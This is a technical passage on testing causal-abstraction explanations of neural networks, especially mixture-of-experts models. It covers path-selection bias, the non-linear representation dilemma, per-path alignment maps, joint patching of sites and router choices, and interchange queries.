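### How a high accuracy can mislead

A researcher may want to leave out pairs of inputs that took different paths, because their sites are hard to match. Leaving them out tests the explanation only on the easiest pairs. Suppose 20% of pairs share a path, and the explanation is right for 95% of those but only 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 51%, but the test would show 95%. Inputs that share a path are also likely to be similar in other ways, so more of the patches may change nothing.

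In a large mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the pairs that use the same experts could remove nearly every pair, because in Ma and colleagues' test even rounding differences usually changed a token's experts in at least one layer. A researcher could instead group pairs by how many experts they share, and report the accuracy and the number of pairs for each group.

Holding the choices fixed keeps all the pairs but tests a different network from the one that actually runs. In the toy network, the explanation "output = 2h + u" is correct for every base run that uses expert A, as long as the experimenter holds that choice fixed. When h becomes 1.5 and u stays at 0, the explanation predicts 3, but the actual network switches to expert B and returns 5.

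Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in dense models in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Researchers often test a circuit, a small set of connections proposed as the cause of a behaviour, by replacing the signals outside it. The circuit then receives unusual inputs and computes different values, which the paper calls "context distortion".

One study compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. A standard score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored better. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 such cases, although the researchers had selected these cases for the test. The study did not involve routing, but it shows that an explanation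 can score well because it suits the conditions of the test.

Recomputing the choices avoids this problem, but the high-level model then has to predict which path the patched network will take, including paths that neither original run used. A model that treats the path as part of the algorithm therefore needs a mechanism for choosing the path, not just a variable that records it.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

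Even with the right patches, a match can be meaningless if the researcher has too much freedom in translating between the network and the high-level model. Information in a network is often spread over many neurons, so researchers use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They copy some of these coordinates from the source run and convert the result back into activations. They can train the map to make the patched outputs match the high-level model as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones.

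Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
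- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it the values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a patch, the map can convert the new values into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The network doesn't have to compute any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

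Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts were sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly only after full training.

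The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a researcher can find one that works on new inputs. When the test prompts used different names from the training prompts, the learned map had low accuracy. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some meaningless matches. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, but they have no general rule for how complex a map may be.

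### Does a separate map for each path add the same freedom?

Sutter and colleagues do not discuss networks with variable paths, but their argument suggests that fitting a separate map for each path probably adds more freedom when fewer inputs share a path. If a network has two paths and thousands of inputs use each, fitting two linear maps instead of one adds little freedom. But in a large mixture-of-experts model, nearly every prompt may take its own path. Each prompt would then have its own map, and these maps together could probably fit almost any algorithm, even if each one is linear.

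The freedom is not quite the same, because the router determines which inputs share a map. Three checks would help to show whether the paths matter:

- Fit the same number of maps to random groups of inputs of the same sizes. If these maps do as well, the paths explain nothing.
- Group similar paths together, and test each map on paths that it was not fitted to.
- Repeat the fitting on a network with random weights.

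Two paths can share an explanation even if they encode values differently and so need separate maps. Suppose both experts double a number, but the site stores 8 as 8 on path A and as −8 on path B. Copying the raw value from B to A gives −16. Using B's map to read the value as 8 and A's map to write it gives 16. Patches between paths can test whether the explanation is shared, so an analysis without them would lack the best evidence that it is.

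### Patching a site and a later choice together

Two explanations can agree on every patch to a single site and still disagree when two sites change together. Kadu and colleagues studied this with pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Let a and b be numbers that summarise an earlier and a later output, and let a₀ be the value of a in the base run. Suppose that when a changes, b recomputes to approximately ma + c. Then single-site patches can hardly detect the interaction

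(a − a₀) × (b − ma − c).

The first factor is zero when only the later site is patched, and the second is close to zero when the later site recomputes. Patching both sites can make both factors large. In 171 of 185 runs, the mean square of this interaction was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching. In 180 runs, this increase was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

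These figures show how visible such an interaction would be, not that the models contain one. Kadu and colleagues designed the analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs shared prompts. In the GPT-2 circuit they tested directly, the interaction was usually small, but in a typical run its maximum was 17.4% of the later head's typical effect.

They did not study routers, but the same reasoning applies to a site and a later choice. In the network that doubles or squares, copying the number alone adds 6 to the output, and copying the choice alone adds 15. A rival explanation says that expert B doubles the number and then adds 15. It fits both patches, but it predicts 31 when the experimenter copies the number and the choice together, while the network returns 64. The interaction is

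64 − 16 − 25 + 10 = 33.

Kadu and colleagues call this four-run comparison a transport contrast. It has the same formula as the mediated interaction in the earlier toy network. An ordinary run on "square 8" would also rule out the rival explanation here, but in a trained model a new prompt changes much more than one site and one choice.

For the same reason, patching router scores alone, as Du and colleagues do, cannot rule out a joint effect of those scores and the source run's activations. Letting the router recompute its choices tests only the combinations of new activations and new experts that the router selects. To test the others, the experimenter has to force the choice of experts.

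### Interchange queries and absent variables

An interchange query, as Lorenz and Tull define it, takes a base input and a source input for each set of variables to copy. The query Inc(A, C) copies the site A and the later choices C. For a base input b and a source input s, its inputs are (b, s, b) if the choices are held at their values from the run on b, and (b, s, s) if they are copied from the run on s. If the choices are recomputed, the query is Inc(A), with inputs (b, s).

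An interchange abstraction requires every interchange query on the high-level model to have a matching query on the network that gives a consistent result. Lorenz and Tull show that this is ordinary causal abstraction restricted to values that arise when the network runs on some input.

If a high-level model treats the path as an implementation detail and has no variable for the choice, it has no query that corresponds to Inc(A, C). Under this definition, it only has to match patches with recomputed choices, so it could pass even if forcing another expert would change the answer. Geiger and colleagues write that ignoring a variable essentially guarantees that changes in it make no difference, but in their shapes example they intervene only on the inputs and the two comparisons, not on the neurons they ignore. Anyone who claims that an explanation holds under any change of path also has to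 test forced choices.

Lorenz and Tull's formalism does not directly cover variables that may be absent. Its causal models have a fixed set of variables, and an intervention can change how a variable gets its value but cannot add or remove variables. A researcher can include "absent" among a variable's possible values, as Geiger and colleagues do in their bubble sort model, but this does not remove the difficulty.

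Suppose a high-level variable for a landmark's city corresponds to the output of expert 3 on one path and expert 17 on another. The group of network variables aligned with it must include both outputs, because the alignment is the same for every run. Copying the group's values from a run that used expert 17 into one that used expert 3 marks expert 3's output as absent, but the router still selects expert 3. The patched run then has no usable value for the city unless the experimenter also copies the router's choice. Aligning the variable with the layer's combined output avoids this problem, but the explanation then can't identify which expert supplied the city.
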